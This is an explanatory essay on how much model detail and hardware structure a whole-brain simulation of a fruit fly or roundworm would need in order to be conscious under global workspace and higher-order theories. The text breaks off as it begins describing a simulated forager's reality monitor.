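# How Much Detail a Simulated Animal Needs to Be Conscious, According to Theories of Consciousness

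## Simulated flies and worms, and the two meanings of detail

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It requires consciousness, but a creature might be conscious without being sentient if it saw colours and heard sounds but nothing ever felt good or bad to it. Neuroscientists now run computer models of entire nervous systems, so far only those of very small animals such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Whether such a model could have experiences, and how much of the animal it would have to include, depends on what consciousness is, and the field has not agreed on a theory of consciousness.

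The word "detail" has two meanings in this debate. Model detail is how finely a simulation represents the animal, from its behaviour down to its molecules. Hardware structure is the physical cause-and-effect organisation of the machine running the simulation, regardless of the program. The same fly brain simulation has equal model detail on a laptop and a specialised chip, but the hardware structure differs.

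The simulated fruit fly is a good test case because several groups have published how their versions work, and they run nearly the same model on very different machines. Researchers disagree about whether living flies feel anything, but we can still ask what a simulated fly would need in order to have experiences, supposing that living flies have them.

### A fly brain from a wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contact points, between them. The FlyWire consortium made one for the brain of an adult fruit fly from electron-microscope images. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned one release of that map into a computer simulation that includes all 127,400 of its proofread neurons.

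Each is a point neuron, a single unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. It has no branches and no internal chemistry. Two quantities describe its state, the voltage v and the synaptic input g acting on it at that moment:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / τ_m

dg/dt = −g / τ_g

A neuron's voltage drifts towards the sum of its resting value (V_rest, −52 millivolts) and its input, g, with a time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds. The input fades with a time constant τ_g of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches the neurons it contacts 1.8 milliseconds later, and the g of each one changes at once by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two cells. The change is positive if the sender is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron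 fires only when roughly 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same instant, or a larger number in quick succession.

Every neuron has the same constants, so parts of this brain differ only in their wiring and signs. Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier experiments and models except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second produced about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. No neuron in the model fires on its own. The experimenter drives some sensory neurons with random spikes for a simulated second, repeats this 30 times, and records where the activity spreads.

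Activity in the model spreads to sensible places. With sugar-sensing neurons driven at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100. They then used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. It lifted for 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would lift it, and for four of the 95 that the model predicted would not. The model also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons labelled by a receptor called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to attraction. These neurons suppressed feeding in the model, and when the team activated them in real flies, the flies fed less readily on weak sugar.

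Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. Without the screen of 106 cell types, the figure is 84%, which is a fairer measure because most cell types in the screen had no effect, and a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87% there.

Two of the misses may come from biology that the model leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis but does nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which lifts that neuron's inhibition of the feeding circuit. The simulated neurons are silent unless something drives them, so the model has no inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. Knocking down a gene that flies need for processing neuropeptides (small signalling proteins that can act at a distance from any synapse)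 had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which suggests that the cell works partly through neuropeptides, which the model lacks.

Shiu and colleagues list many things their model leaves out. It ignores the shape of neurons and the differences between receptors, and it omits gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, because the microscope images do not show them. It has no internal states such as hunger, and its synapse strengths never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. A computer classifier inferred each neuron's transmitter from the images and labeled about 7% of the neurons as releasing dopamine, octopamine or serotonin. In a living fly these neuromodulators adjust how whole circuits respond, but the model treats them as ordinary excitation. The model also treats glutamate as always inhibitory, although in flies it can also be excitatory. When the team made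 glutamate excitatory instead, bitter taste and the Ir94e neurons no longer had a suppressing effect.

### A body for the fly, and a larger brain

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of this brain model steering a simulated body towards slices of virtual banana, stopping on the way to clean its antennae. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how this works. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints, virtual eyes and virtual antennae, according to EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*. Contact with virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few output cells, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. DNa01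 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, another group triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

A living fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. The simulation uses only a few, and the company chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers, adapted from earlier work and trained to imitate walking flies. The company also feeds the output of a separate model of the visual system into the simulated brain, but calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. The simulation largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormones and internal state.

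The company's public statements went further. Wright reported in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly "a copy of a biological brain", and that the company put the match between virtual and real neural firing at 95%. The 2024 paper does not support that figure for neural firing, and in it Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The closest number in their data comes from the light-activation screen, where 101 of 106 predictions were right, but these were yes-or-no predictions about a single motor neuron.

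The newest version of the model has more neurons but does not simulate each one in more detail. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulates the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. They are still point neurons, with the same time constants, delay and resting period that Shiu and colleagues used. Ye showed the network images of handwritten digits through its visual neurons, trained a simple readout on 554 other neurons, and got the right digit about 87% of the time. He did not attach a body or test fly behaviour. The digit result shows that the hardware runs the network correctly, but it tells us little about flies.

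The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and projects such as OpenWorm, which The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* mentions alongside Eon's fly, have worked on simulating it for years. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) describes an early version that moved like a worm, though its body was a wireframe with springs for muscles. More recent models join nerves, body and surroundings in a loop and reproduce basic behaviours. Yet Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student working on the problem, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that researchers have long had the worm's complete wiring diagram and still have not managed to emulate its brain activity. So a simulation can include every part of a nervous system without faithfully reproducing its activity,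 even when there are only 302 neurons.

### Five steps of model detail

The standard scale of model detail comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report on copying human brains into computers. The report adapted a hierarchy that John Fiala had introduced at a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its eleven levels run from high-level information-processing modules at the top to quantum interactions between molecules at the bottom. From the spiking network down, most levels keep what the level above represents and add to it. For questions about consciousness, the eleven levels reduce fairly well to four steps, with one more above them for models that copy only what an animal does.

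| Step | What the simulation represents | Levels in the 2008 scale | Fly example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Outward movements and responses, produced by any means | None | Virtual fly with a trained network as its controller |
| Cognitive architecture | Functional modules and the information that passes between them | 1–3 | A program with separate modules for taste, memory and steering |
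| Point neurons | Every neuron as a single unit, with its connections and spikes | 4 | The whole-brain models described above |
| Full biophysics and neuromodulators | Branching shape, ion channels, local voltages, chemical modulation | 5 and part of 6 | Proposed, not built for a whole fly |
| Molecules and metabolism | Metabolites, proteins, gene expression, at the limit single molecules | Rest of 6 to 11 | None |

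The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* clearly reproduces only behaviour. Researchers trained an artificial neural network on recordings of real flies walking and flying, and the network moves a simulated body the same way. Nothing in that network corresponds to a neuron in a fly. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the virtual fly is a simulation, which mimics outward results, whereas an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some chosen level. Eon's fly has a brain that belongs to the point-neuron step, but its gait comes from controllers trained by imitation, so we can infer very little about its brain from its walking, the most lifelike thing in the video.

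Most psychological theories operate at the level of cognitive architecture: which modules exist, what each one stores and where its output goes. A programmer could write a model of a fly at this level without simulating any neurons. A point-neuron model should also contain the fly's architecture, because the wiring implements it, unless the model's simplifications have removed it. For example, a simulated brain whose synapses never change has no working system for learning, even if its connectome is accurate.

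Collins sketched what an insect model one level more detailed than point neurons would need: neurons divided into many compartments with their own voltages, synapses that strengthen with use, signalling chemicals that spread and react, glial cells (the non-neuronal cells of the brain) and hormones. He estimated that simulating a fly brain takes about 10⁹ arithmetic operations a second with point neurons and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with compartments, over a million times more.

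Ranking models on a single scale of detail hides the fact that a model can be detailed in some respects and not in others. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades models separately on wiring, cell types, plasticity, neuron detail, neuromodulation and timing, and found no model that did well on all of them. Shiu's model has a measured connectome, which puts it near the top of the wiring scale, but it has no neuromodulation. A claim that a theory requires "more detail" than point neurons is therefore clearer if it names the dimension.

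The participants at the 2007 workshop mostly thought that emulating a human brain would take a level of detail between a spiking network and a model that includes neurotransmitter concentrations, levels 4 to 6 on the scale. This is not an estimate of the detail needed for consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", a copy with the same kind of subjective states as the original brain, as a separate criterion of success and decline to examine it. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness.

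### One model, several machines

The fly model shows that the structure of the hardware can vary while the model's detail stays the same. Shiu and colleagues ran their model in Brian 2, a simulator for ordinary processors. Each neuron is an entry in the computer's memory. The processor fetches the numbers that describe it, updates them, writes them back and moves on to other entries. A simulated second takes about five minutes on one processor thread.

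Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the same model on twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Neuromorphic chips like these have physical circuits wired like neurons and synapses, unlike a conventional stored-program computer. Loihi 2 has many small cores, each with its own memory for the neurons assigned to it, and the cores send each other spikes as messages. Some fly neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, far more than one core can store, so the team had to split the network unevenly and compress its connections. They also rounded and capped the connection strengths. To check the result, they repeated the sugar experiment, with about 20 taste neurons firing at 150 spikes a second. They compared average firing rates over many runs because the random input makes each run slightly different, even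 on the same machine. The neuromorphic version ran orders of magnitude faster than the conventional one.

Ye's version uses a third kind of machine, a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA), which simulates 100 milliseconds of the fly's time in about 87 milliseconds. The 166,700 neurons take turns on seven processing units, each of which updates six neurons at a time, so no neuron has its own circuit. Between turns, a neuron is stored as 24 bits in the chip's memory. "Neuromorphic" is also a loose term. Wang and colleagues note that most neuromorphic systems build their neurons from digital logic, while a few, such as the BrainScaleS machines in Europe, use analogue circuits. Anyone who thinks the physical organisation of the machine matters will therefore have to look at the particular chip rather than rely on the label.

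Whether two simulations run "the same model" also depends on the standard of comparison. Ye compressed the numbers that describe each neuron to fit the network on his chip, and only 42% of the spikes then exactly matched those of the uncompressed version. The overall rhythm of activity was almost identical, with correlations above 0.99, and all 10,000 digit classifications were unchanged. The compressed network is therefore the same if we compare firing rates and behaviour, but not if we compare exact spikes. Which standard matters for consciousness is in dispute.

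### Critical level, realization, and what counts as enough

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers and academics, frames the dispute in terms of a critical level. A theory's critical level is the coarsest level of description that settles whether a system is conscious. If two systems match at that level, then on that theory either both are conscious or neither is, however much they differ at finer levels. If the critical level for a fly were the pattern of spikes among its neurons, ion channels would matter only through their effect on spikes, and a point-neuron model with the right spikes would be conscious if a molecular one was. Theorists disagree widely about the critical level, and some tie consciousness to the physical machine or the living body, which adding detail to a model can't supply.

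The scale of detail leaves open a further condition, which is whether a system realizes an organisation or only represents it for an observer. A system realizes an organisation when its own workings have that organisation. Wright recalls the neuroscientist Anil Seth's example that a computer simulating a rainstorm does not get wet inside. A pocket calculator, however, really does add. Computational functionalism is the view that consciousness is like addition in this respect, so carrying out the right computation is enough for it, whatever the material. Many computer scientists find this view natural, but Chandaria and colleagues stress that it is contested. Sandberg and Bostrom's "mind emulation" relies on a related assumption, that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems.

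According to Wright, Eon Systems believes that a simulation that perfectly reproduced every neuronal firing would be conscious. This belief combines two claims, that computation is sufficient for consciousness and that neuronal firing is a fine enough level of detail to capture the relevant computation. One could accept the first claim but think that the relevant computation happens partly in dendrites or in the slow chemistry of neuromodulators. One could also agree that nothing finer than firing matters but deny that a conventional computer has the organisation it simulates.

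It also matters whether a given level of detail is meant to be necessary or sufficient for consciousness. If neuromodulators are necessary, no simulation without them is conscious, including the present fly models, whatever else they get right. If point neurons are sufficient, any faithful point-neuron simulation of a conscious animal is conscious, though a cruder model might be too. Arguments that a simulation lacks some biological feature usually claim only that the feature is necessary, so they can rule out consciousness in a simulated fly but can't, on their own, establish what would be enough for it.

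Claims that some level of detail is enough for consciousness assume a faithful simulation, and the existing simulated flies may not be faithful enough. Shiu's model has point-neuron detail, but it probably treats some excitatory connections as inhibitory or the reverse, it lacks gap junctions, and unlike a living brain it is silent without stimulation. It was also wrong about one in six of the predictions tested outside the screen. Someone who was sure that point-neuron detail is enough, and that flies are conscious, would still have to decide whether such a model copies the fly's organisation or is something simpler with the same wiring.

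## What global workspace theory requires of a simulated animal

To be conscious under global workspace theory, a simulated fly has to copy the way a fly's brain shares information. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who first proposed the theory, described the mind as a collection of specialised processes, such as vision, hearing, memory and movement, that run unconsciously and in parallel. These processes handle familiar situations on their own. When something new happens that no single process can deal with, according to the summary in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a small part of the information enters a shared store, the global workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processes at once. For example, a driver on a familiar road steers and brakes without much thought. If a dog runs out, the sight of it reaches the systems that steer, speak and form memories, so she can swerve,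 shout, and describe the dog an hour later. On Baars's theory, she is conscious of the dog because the information is available to so many systems.

The workspace holds very little, so contents have to compete to enter it. Baars compared it to a small lit stage in a dark theatre, with the specialised processes as the audience, as Chandaria and colleagues explain. The theory includes this limit to explain why we experience only a few things at a time, one after another. A system that sent all its contents to every process all the time would have no workspace in Baars's sense.

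The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux gave the theory a biological form, the global neuronal workspace. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, the broadcast in this version runs through neurons with long axons, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. Dehaene and Changeux simulated such a network in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. Every stimulus, however brief, caused a short pulse of activity in the two areas nearest the input. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, activity also spread to the higher areas, which excited the lower ones in return, so the activity sustained itself. They called this sudden spread "ignition". It involves only a group of neurons, spread over many areas, that all represent the same object and inhibit the neurons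 representing rival objects.

Some theorists think global workspace theory explains only access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action, and leaves open why broadcast should feel like anything. Dehaene disagrees, writing in a passage quoted in *Are we ever aware of concepts?* that global availability is "precisely what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". The theory has implications for experience in simulated animals only if he is right.

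### Ignition in an experiment

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, looked for ignition in twelve people by varying how easily they could see a digit without changing the digit itself. The digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 milliseconds. After a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds, four letters appeared around the same spot. If the letters follow quickly enough, they mask the digit and people do not see it. On each trial, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". During the task, 128 electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

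The ratings bunched at the two ends of the scale. As the delay grew, the share of digits that people saw jumped from low to high between about 33 and 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of 44. Del Cul and colleagues used this threshold to separate brain activity that goes with the stimulus from activity that goes with seeing it. Activity of the second kind should show a similar jump at the same delay.

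The researchers first subtracted the response to the mask alone to isolate the waves caused by the digit. Two of the early waves barely changed with the delay. A later one, the N2, grew steadily as the delay lengthened, because the mask cut it off later. Only the P3, which began to differ between conditions about 270 to 300 milliseconds after the digit appeared, followed the S-shaped curve of the reports. A second comparison used only trials with a delay of 50 milliseconds, when people sometimes saw the digit and sometimes missed it. The recordings were identical until about 270 milliseconds, and then activity surged on the trials where people saw the digit. The estimated sources of the surge were frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain, along with renewed activity in the visual areas that had responded first.

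This is close to what the neuronal theory predicts, though the division between seen and unseen digits is less sharp than the word "ignition" suggests. Digits that people missed at 50 milliseconds still produced a small, brief version of the later waves. People also did better than chance at judging some digits they said they had not seen. Del Cul and colleagues warn that their statistics for the P3 were weak, that more sensitive recordings might find an earlier difference between seen and unseen digits, and that the correlation doesn't show that late activity causes the experience. Participants had to report on every trial, so part of the late activity might come from deciding and reporting.

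Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, addressed the problem of reporting by playing faint vowels in noise to twenty people, who had to identify the vowels in one session and had no task involving them in another. If conscious processing is all-or-none, a sound near the threshold should cause strong late activity on some trials and almost none on others, so activity should vary most between trials there. A response that only grew with loudness, however steeply, would not produce that peak in variation. Sergent and colleagues found the all-or-none pattern from about 250 to 300 milliseconds onwards, with or without the task. Without the task, however, the frontal areas associated with executive control were no longer part of the network.

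That last result matters for insects, which have no frontal cortex. If the split between high and low activity can occur without the frontal executive areas, consciousness may depend on the pattern of activity rather than on the areas that produce it in a person making a report. The Cogitate experiments later tested the theory's claims about frontal areas more directly.

### What each version asks of a model

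Baars's original version, usually called the cognitive version, describes specialised processes, a small store, competition to enter it, and broadcast. Because it does not refer to neurons, the critical level is cognitive architecture, the second of the five steps of detail. A program with separate modules for taste, vision, memory and steering would be detailed enough if it also had a workspace that linked them. Simulating each neuron or molecule would not strengthen the case that the program is conscious, and the choice of machine would not matter as long as the program implemented a workspace on it.

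Finer detail could still be useful in practice to someone building a simulated fly, because nobody has a diagram of the fly's cognitive architecture to write the modules from. Copying every neuron and synapse is a way to copy the architecture without understanding it, in the hope of also copying a workspace, if the fly has one.

The neuronal version is harder to interpret because its proponents describe how a global workspace works in the human brain and do not always say which features are required. On the most permissive reading, long axons and ignition are how primates implement Baars's architecture, and the critical level is the same as in his version. Some of Dehaene's writing fits this reading. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* quotes him and his colleagues as holding that consciousness "arises from specific types of information-processing computations", which the brain's hardware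 carries out.

On a stricter reading, a simulation must also have ignition. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three requirements for a visual stimulus to become conscious. Neurons in the visual areas must represent it explicitly in their firing. Their activity must be strong and long enough to reach a second stage of processing. And activity flowing up from the senses must combine with amplification from above to ignite a self-sustaining state across the brain. A program that copies the winning item into a list for other modules to read has a broadcast but no ignition. Ignition would require many units that excite one another in loops, and enough inhibition for one coalition to suppress the others. That is more than the second step requires, but point neurons may be enough, since Dehaene and Changeux found ignition in a computer simulation much smaller than a brain.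 Their result also raises the question of whether even toy programs would qualify.

Some finer detail might matter because it shapes the dynamics. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, cite recent modelling in which one type of receptor, AMPA, lets sensory areas respond quickly, while a slower one, NMDA, helps keep activity going in the prefrontal cortex after the stimulus has gone. A model in which every synapse acts at the same speed may therefore fail to ignite where the real brain would. Adding a second, slower input to each point neuron could fix this without the model having to include branching dendrites or individual receptor molecules.

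Changeux himself is cautious about how far the theory extends to machines. He and his co-authors say explicitly that they do not claim an artificial system would need the brain's mechanisms. Yet they think today's modular AI systems may come close to access consciousness by broadcasting information between modules, while still lacking subjective experience. They also suspect that the brain's chemical diversity helps make experience possible. Anyone who agrees with them is adding a further condition to the workspace, and whether a simulated fly counts as conscious would depend on what that condition is.

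The strictest reading makes the primate cortex part of the definition, which would mean that no insect is conscious and neither is any faithful simulation of one, however detailed. This seems hard to justify, since the theory explains consciousness by what the long-range neurons do, and another kind of tissue might do the same thing.

### Why more detail cannot add a workspace

Suppose a fly has no workspace. Its taste neurons affect feeding, its eyes affect steering, and its antennae trigger grooming, but nothing in its brain selects one item and makes it available to all these systems. Even a simulation of every molecule in that fly would reproduce the same separate pathways, so according to global workspace theory it would not be conscious.

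On the cognitive version of the theory, a crude program with a workspace would be a better candidate for consciousness than a perfect copy of a fly without one. For example, a simulated forager could have four modules and a single slot that holds one item at a time. The smell of food, a looming shadow and a memory of a nest would compete for the slot, and all four modules would receive the winning item. The forager might walk badly and resemble no real animal, but its design would include a workspace. A copied fly would have a workspace only if the real fly has one.

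Detail does matter, because simplifying a simulation can remove a workspace that the animal has. The probability that a simulated fly has a workspace is roughly the probability that flies have one multiplied by the probability that the model preserves it. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that flies have a workspace and a 50% chance that a point-neuron model preserves it, the simulation has a 15% chance of having one. Even a perfect model would have only a 30% chance. (A simplification might also create a workspace by accident, but there is no reason to expect it.) Past a certain point, learning more about living flies changes the estimate more than improving the simulation does.

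### Whether insects and worms have a workspace

Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, concludes that whether insects could be conscious depends on the version of the theory. The cognitive version allows for conscious insects, and he mentions research suggesting that insects have attention much like that of primates, and that bees and flies have working memory. Attention selects among competing stimuli and working memory holds a little information for use, which are two of the things a workspace needs. The neuronal version makes consciousness in insects hard to defend if it requires prefrontal networks. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review the evidence on attention, emotion, prediction, the self and sleep, and say that there is still no formal certainty about insect consciousness.

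Researchers who look for a workspace in the insect brain usually point to the mushroom bodies, paired structures important for learning and memory. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* compares them to the prefrontal cortex because they receive input from several senses and help adjust behaviour to the animal's state. The same paper describes the central complex, in the middle of the brain, as important for navigation and choosing actions. In fruit flies, this structure combines the direction the fly is heading with its need for sleep. The review *Honeybee Sentience* applies workspace theory directly to bees and treats the mushroom bodies as the place where information comes together.

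The anatomy of the bee's mushroom bodies is better evidence for integration than for broadcast. Global workspace theory requires more than combining many inputs to reach a decision, which even a thermostat wired to several sensors does to a small degree. Contents must also compete for limited capacity, and the selected content must go back out to the specialised processes, so that what the bee has just smelled can affect how it sees, what it remembers and where it flies. An experiment showing that the mushroom bodies send one selected item at a time to many other systems would be much stronger evidence than the convergence of vision and smell.

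The best-known argument for insect consciousness relies on Bjorn Merker's theory that the basis of human consciousness is in the midbrain, not on a workspace theory. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein make this argument, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. In vertebrates, midbrain structures such as the superior colliculus combine the senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings. Barron and Klein argue that the central complex does the same for insects, and that insects therefore have experiences. They don't extend this to nematodes, because a hungry worm moves about more but shows no sign of heading for food it can't sense. Overgaard objects that Barron and Klein treat the location of human consciousness as settled. Defenders of the neuronal workspace theory have a more specific reason to reject the argument, because their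 theory contradicts Merker's claim that the midbrain is sufficient for consciousness without a cortex. So evidence that the central complex models the fly's position can't simply be added to the evidence for a workspace.

Farisco, Evers and Changeux attribute their lowest grade of consciousness, "minimal consciousness", to "simple organisms, like rats or mice". Their criteria are spontaneous movement, and the ability to store representations of sights and sounds and use them to approach, avoid and explore. Taken literally, these criteria seem to include animals simpler than rodents. Honeybees, for example, remember long routes to flowers and how to handle the flowers. Either insects are minimally conscious too, or the criteria leave out something that Changeux and his colleagues take for granted in mammals.

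The case for a global workspace is weaker in *C. elegans*. The cognitive version of the theory sets no minimum number of neurons, so having only 302 does not by itself rule out a workspace. But a workspace connects specialised processes that otherwise work separately, and it is unclear whether such a small nervous system has them. Signals in a small network may also reach most of it within a few steps whether or not they have been selected, so activity spreading throughout a faithful simulation of the worm would be weak evidence of broadcast.

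Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who accepts workspace theory for humans, doubts that there is a fact about whether other animals are conscious. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he argues that they have arrangements that resemble the human workspace in some respects and differ in others. If consciousness is nothing more than the kind of broadcast humans have, then once we know these similarities and differences, there is no further fact about whether the resemblance is close enough. There would be such a fact if consciousness were an extra ingredient that each species either had or lacked. If Carruthers is right, there is also no fact about whether a perfect simulation of a fly is conscious, and adding detail would not change that. A program modeled closely on the human workspace could then be a clearer case than any insect.

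### The point-neuron fly against the conditions

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues largely meets the requirement for specialised processes, since its wiring contains distinct circuits for taste, grooming and steering. It also represents some stimuli explicitly, since particular neurons fire in response to sugar.

The model has some of the competition that global workspace theory requires. Bitter taste suppresses its response to sugar, as it should. But this competition takes place within the feeding system and decides only whether the proboscis extends. Competition for a workspace would be between sugar and other kinds of stimuli, such as a moving shadow or dust on the antennae, and the losing signal would briefly be kept from the rest of the brain. The published experiments do not test for this.

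Ignition looks doubtful in this model. Its equations imply that a neuron's voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after a brief burst of input and, unless the neuron fires, loses more than 98% of the rise within 100 milliseconds. All the synapses share one fast time constant, and the model has nothing like the slow receptors that help sustain activity in models of the cortex. Activity can therefore outlast its cause only if loops of neurons keep re-exciting one another. The fly's wiring may allow this, but Shiu and colleagues drove the sensory neurons throughout each simulated second, so their results don't show what happens once the input stops. Their neurons are also silent without input, whereas in Dehaene and Changeux's model spontaneous activity helps determine whether a stimulus ignites the network.

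Even if the model selected one item and broadcast it everywhere, many of the systems that ought to use it are missing or disconnected. One of the main uses of broadcast content is memory, and the simulated fly can't learn. The missing gap junctions may matter here too. *Phenomenal interface theory* describes theoretical work suggesting that adjustable gap junctions in the mushroom bodies could help insects learn long sequences of actions. Eon's virtual body adds little, because separate controllers produce its gait.

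An experimenter could check much of this directly, since every neuron in the model can be inspected. They would stimulate the sugar neurons for 50 milliseconds and repeat the run many times at each of several strengths. Ignition would appear as activity that persists after the input ends and reaches circuits unrelated to feeding. Sergent and colleagues' test also applies, because the random input makes every run slightly different. If the model ignites, runs near the threshold should split into those with a lot of late activity and those with hardly any. A negative result could mean either that living flies lack ignition or that the model fails to reproduce it. Adding slow synapses, spontaneous firing and neuromodulators one at a time, and repeating the test after each, would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that recordings from real flies showed what activity the model should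 reproduce.

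## What higher-order theories require of a simulated animal

Higher-order theories share the claim that a mental state is conscious only if the system has a higher-order representation of it, which is known as the Transitivity Principle. First-order states represent the world, while higher-order representations represent the system's own mental states. Even if a fly's brain broadcast the smell of sugar to all its systems, on a higher-order theory the fly would not be conscious of the smell unless it also represented itself as smelling sugar. According to *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*, defenders often cite absent-minded driving and blindsight. In blindsight, some people with damage to the visual cortex can correctly guess where an object is while insisting that they see nothing. On a higher-order theory, they perceive the object but do not represent themselves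 as perceiving it.

*What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* explains that any machine that tells one input from another has first-order states, including a detector that outputs "red" when light of a certain wavelength arrives. Today's simulated flies have many first-order states, since their taste neurons respond to sugar and not to dust, but this doesn't establish whether anything in the flies represents those states.

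Chandaria and colleagues describe a standard objection to the shared claim. If a state needs a higher-order representation to be conscious, that representation would seem to need another one above it, and so on endlessly. Higher-order theorists answer that the top representation is normally unconscious. Critics then ask how an unconscious state can make another state conscious. Theorists usually reply that being conscious of a smell just is representing oneself as smelling it, so the higher-order state doesn't have to transfer anything. This reply won't convince anyone who rejects that definition, but on this view a programmer would need to build only one extra layer.

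### Three versions of the extra layer

For the philosopher David Rosenthal, the higher-order representation is a thought. He holds that nobody has a conscious state without being "subjectively aware" of having it, a phrase that *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* quotes from him. The thought might be "I am smelling sugar" rather than "there is sugar here". It must also seem direct, so someone who believes she is angry only because her therapist says so is not made consciously angry by that belief. A simulated fly would therefore need some concept of itself and of smelling, and the ability to combine them without inferring from its own behaviour that it is smelling something.

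Rosenthal also doubts that an animal gains much from its mental states being conscious. In a passage quoted in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, he suggests that their consciousness may be a by-product "of psychological processes already in place". If so, a fly with higher-order thoughts might behave just like a fly without them, and there would have been little selection for them in an animal that lacked the underlying processes. We could then learn very little from a simulated fly's behavior about whether it had higher-order thoughts.

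Richard Brown, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux have defended a second version, in which the experience consists in having the higher-order representation, whether or not there is a matching first-order state. Taken literally, this means a program that represented itself as smelling sugar could have that experience without a working sense of smell. *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* (Brown, 2014) describes the representation as thought-like and as representing the subject herself. According to a review of LeDoux's book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, he holds that higher-order consciousness depends on a mental model in working memory, sustained by loops of activity between brain areas. On this account, a simulated fly would need a working memory that held a model of the fly's own states, not just a memory of where food was. The reviewer asks why this kind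 of re-representation is anything more than ordinary cognition. If it isn't, a program with no neurons could do it.

Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, requires much less. Sensory neurons fire spontaneously, and brains reuse their sensory areas to imagine and remember, so an animal needs a way to tell which activity reflects the world. Lau proposes that a mechanism, which is prefrontal in humans, classifies sensory activity as a response to the world or as noise. A sensory state becomes conscious when the mechanism classifies it as a response to the world. This happens automatically, so the animal needs no concept of itself or of smelling. Lau adds that the result must reach the system that forms beliefs and guides action.

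All three versions have a coarse critical level. Chandaria and colleagues classify higher-order thought theory as fully computational functionalist, and the theory describes an arrangement of representations. A program at the level of cognitive architecture could contain such an arrangement, on any machine that actually ran the program, though LeDoux's sustained loops might be easier to reproduce with point neurons. As with the workspace, simulating an animal in more detail cannot add a higher-order layer that the animal lacks. The versions differ in how much structure they require, and a fly is far more likely to have a reality monitor than thoughts about itself.

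### A forager with and without a reality monitor

A simulated forager might have an odour sensor, a memory module and a steering module. A flower upwind raises the average sensor reading from 0 to 1, and random noise makes single readings vary around the average. Half the places the forager visits have a flower. The memory module can start a search for a past smell by replaying it through the same channel. The steering module sends the forager upwind whenever the reading is above 0.5, whether a flower, noise or a memory raised it.

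Now add a monitor with three inputs: the reading x, the sensor's current noise level s (the standard deviation, estimated from how much recent readings jump about), and a signal that the memory module sends whenever it replays a smell. If no replay is running, the monitor uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that there is a flower:

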